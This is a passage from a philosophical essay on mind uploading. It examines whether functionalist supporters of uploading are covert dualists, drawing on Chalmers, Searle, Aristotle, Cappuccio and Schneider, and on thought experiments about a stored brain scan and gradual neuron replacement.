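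Chalmers, who thinks that uploads could be conscious, is a dualist about properties, not substances. An electron's mass and charge are distinct properties, but its charge can't exist apart from the electron. Similarly, if Chalmers is right, an upload would be conscious because its own organisation brought experience with it, and nothing would have to leave the brain. Lawrence reads him as making information a fundamental ingredient of the universe, and uses this to argue that the mind is less closely tied to the body. But Chalmers suggested, speculatively, that information in physical systems might have an experiential aspect as well as a physical one, which doesn't support the idea of experience without a physical system.

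Searle calls anyone a dualist who thinks that the mental has no intrinsic connection with the brain's actual properties. This charge is weaker than saying that supporters of uploading believe in minds without bodies. Yet he allowed that Martians might have minds even though their brains were "made of different stuff", and considered this an empirical question. He must therefore think that human and Martian brains could share something that doesn't depend on human chemistry. He calls it the brain's causal powers, and functionalists call it organisation. Chalmers would add that the organisation of a running physical system also consists of causal relations, unlike a program printed on paper. Searle and the functionalists disagree about which causal properties are enough for a mind, and calling one side dualist doesn't help to settle that.

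Jaeger similarly says that living and nonliving matter differ in how they are organised, not in what they are made of. He denies that anyone could list in advance everything a neuron does, because cells keep changing their behaviour according to their history and surroundings. A ship's planks have fixed jobs and the crew can replace them in dry dock, but surgeons would have to replace neurons while the brain was running, and they could never be sure that a new part did everything the old one had done. If he is right, the medium claim is doubtful, but the people who accept it would be wrong about neurons, which doesn't mean they believe in souls.

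### Aristotle's alternative

A pattern that always needs something to realise it is more like Aristotle's form than Descartes's soul. In *De Anima*, Aristotle defined the soul as the form of a living body, and thought it as unnecessary to ask whether soul and body are one as to ask whether wax and its shape are one. If an eye were an animal, he added, its soul would be sight. When the eye is destroyed, no sight remains to go elsewhere. Aristotle allowed that one part of the intellect might be an exception, but a functionalist doesn't have to accept that. Putnam welcomed the comparison, writing in the 1970s that what interests us, as Aristotle saw, is "form and not matter".

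This is a good answer to the accusation of Cartesianism, but Aristotle's view of the soul does not support uploading. He ridiculed the Pythagoreans for supposing that any soul could enter any body. He compared this to saying that carpentry could enter flutes, since a soul needs its own body just as a craft needs its own tools. The classicist Myles Burnyeat argued that, for Aristotle, an animal's flesh and organs are essentially alive, so they are not a neutral material that could gain or lose a mind. Putnam and Martha Nussbaum defended a reading of Aristotle closer to functionalism.

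Aristotle also pointed out that nobody can make a saw out of wool. A functionalist can agree, since a woollen saw wouldn't cut, and add that steel and diamond both would. But she still has to show that silicon is more like steel than like wool, which is the medium claim again.

### A scan on a shelf

It is harder to answer the charge that supporters of uploading treat a pattern as a thing that travels. Suppose technicians scan a dying woman's brain, destroying it in the process, and save the result as a file that nobody runs for a hundred years. Does the woman exist during that century, and if so, as what?

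The magnetised spots on the disk only describe how her brain was organised, as a wiring diagram would. They don't affect one another as her neurons did, so a functionalist can deny that she is on the disk and agree with Fuchs that the disk has no point of view.

The woman's case differs from that of a patient whose brain activity stops during surgery. For certain operations on the aorta, surgeons cool the patient to about 18 degrees Celsius and stop the circulation for up to about half an hour, while the brain shows no electrical activity. The patient later wakes up, and nobody thinks a new person has arrived. During the operation, the patient's neurons remain connected as before and would start to act on one another again if someone warmed them. The spots on the disk would not do this, because someone would first have to build or program a machine with the organisation the spots describe.

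A second answer is that the woman exists as an abstract pattern. On the usual view of abstract things, this makes survival far too easy. If the number seven existed before anyone could count, her pattern existed before she was born, and it will still exist if someone wipes the disk. Everyone would then be immortal already, with or without a scan. Some philosophers think that novels are abstract but come into existence when someone writes them, and her pattern might likewise have come into existence with her. It would then not have existed before her birth, but it still wouldn't feel, remember or wait for anything. Storing the pattern could preserve it, as storage preserves a novel, but wouldn't give her the further experiences she wanted.

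A third answer is that she stops existing when her brain is destroyed and starts again when someone runs the file. A chess game can have a gap like this. Players used to adjourn long games overnight and could resume the same game from a written record, on another board with different pieces. This is the best comparison for a supporter of uploading, because a particular event continues in new material after a period when only a record existed. But it is the same game because the players and the tournament rules treat it as the same. If two pairs of players continued from the same position on separate boards, an arbiter could decide which was the original game, though it is hard to believe that such a ruling could settle whether a dead woman will feel the next toothache.

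The last answer is that a new subject begins when the file runs. Functionalism doesn't determine whether we should prefer this to the third answer. On both answers, though, there is no subject during the century. The disk and the description on it last, but nobody travels from the old brain to the new computer.

Cappuccio (2017), in *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory*, thinks the real mistake supporters of uploading make is to reduce minds to immaterial formal patterns and still expect to identify them as individuals. He doesn't blame functionalism or the computational theory of mind, and he treats the possibility of artificial consciousness as secondary. If ten thousand disks hold the woman's file, there is still only one pattern. If two computers run it, there is one pattern at the start, but there are two subjects, as with the two uploads in separate rooms.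 We can learn from the pattern what kind of subject we have, but not how many there are or which one is hers.

On embodied theories, as Cappuccio understands them, the identity of an individual mind depends on the details of its physical constituents. This solves the problem of counting minds, since two computers are easy to tell apart. But it creates another problem, because people keep their identity while their constituents change. Cappuccio himself asks whether embodied theorists can refute the view they oppose.

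Susan Schneider has a related objection to the slogan that the mind is the brain's software. The program that two laptops have in common is abstract, like an equation. It has no location and doesn't cause anything. Minds do cause things, as when hunger makes someone go to the fridge, so a mind can't be a program. Defenders of the slogan can reasonably reply that they mean a running program, which makes the mind concrete again. But a run takes place on a particular machine at a particular time, and copying the program to another machine ordinarily starts another run. Someone who accepts this reply can therefore no longer argue that the woman survives merely because her program does.

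An individual need not be a lump of matter. A sound, for example, is a particular event that can pass from the air into water. Two exactly similar sounds are still two events, which we tell apart by where they started and how they spread. A sound is not a substance in Descartes's sense, since it always depends on whatever is vibrating. If a subject is a process in this sense, it could perhaps pass from neurons to chips during gradual replacement, because each new part joins activity that is already under way. Supporters of gradual replacement are therefore not claiming that an abstraction travels, whether or not they are right about what a subject is. A pattern stored on a disk is more like a recording of a sound, which is silent until someone plays it, and playing it makes a new sound.

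### Contempt for the body

Some enthusiasts do seem to despise the body. Hauskeller quotes one who looks forward to discarding "our messy, aging, flesh-and-bones body". In *Posthuman Pleasures*, a review of Hayles's book, Weiss describes Moravec's hope for a "truly bodiless mind" that has entered cyberspace and no longer has even an image of a body. Fuchs criticises the attitude that the body is obsolete and the mind has to overcome it, which Žalec suggests calling "technognosticism".

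The charge is fair to these writers, but it concerns their values, not the nature of minds. A person can want a mechanical heart to replace a failing one without despising the body. Someone who likes having a body could refuse uploading while believing that it works, and a hermit who despises the body could be sure that no machine will ever think. The charge would not apply even to Descartes, who wrote in the Sixth Meditation that he was not in his body as a sailor is in a ship, because he feels pain when it is injured instead of simply noticing the damage.

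The comparison with gnosticism is also inexact. The gnostics hoped to escape from matter, while people who want to be uploaded hope to move to matter that lasts longer. Moravec's bodiless mind would still need a computer, and Sandberg and Bostrom planned to give their emulations bodies because they expected emulations without bodies to do badly.

Hayles describes a more moderate attitude, on which having a biological body is "an accident of history". That could be true even if the body matters, just as a person's native language is an accident of history but losing it would be terrible. Hauskeller argues that we love people partly for how they hold a knife or sip their tea, and that an upload would be at best a stripped-down version of the self. This is a reason to care a great deal about what sort of body an upload would get. It might also be a reason to refuse uploading, but it doesn't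 make the idea of uploading incoherent.

### Giving up the transfer

A functionalist could also drop the transfer claim. She can keep the sufficiency and medium claims and add that running the dying woman's file would create someone new. Then nothing needs to leave the brain, and she doesn't have to treat a pattern as an individual that lasts from one medium to the next. Putnam's hypothesis was about what pain is, and he could have defended it without any view about survival. But most people who want to be uploaded want to live longer, and on this view they would have to expect to die. They might still care about leaving behind someone who shared their memories and finished their work.

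The charge does hold against people who think that a person is a pattern and that saving the pattern is enough to save her. Moravec and Kurzweil write this way, and so does anyone who calls a file on a disk a backup of a person. The charge mostly doesn't apply to Sandberg and Bostrom, because their roadmap sets personal identity aside. It doesn't apply to Chalmers either, as long as he relies on gradual replacement. If he argues from there that someone could survive an instant destructive scan, he has to explain what, besides a description, connects the subject before the scan to the subject after it.

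Even so, "dualism" is not quite the right name for the mistake. Descartes's soul was supposed to be an individual thing that belonged to one person and could still be hers after her body died. A pattern would be less use to her, because any number of subjects could have it and none of them need be her.
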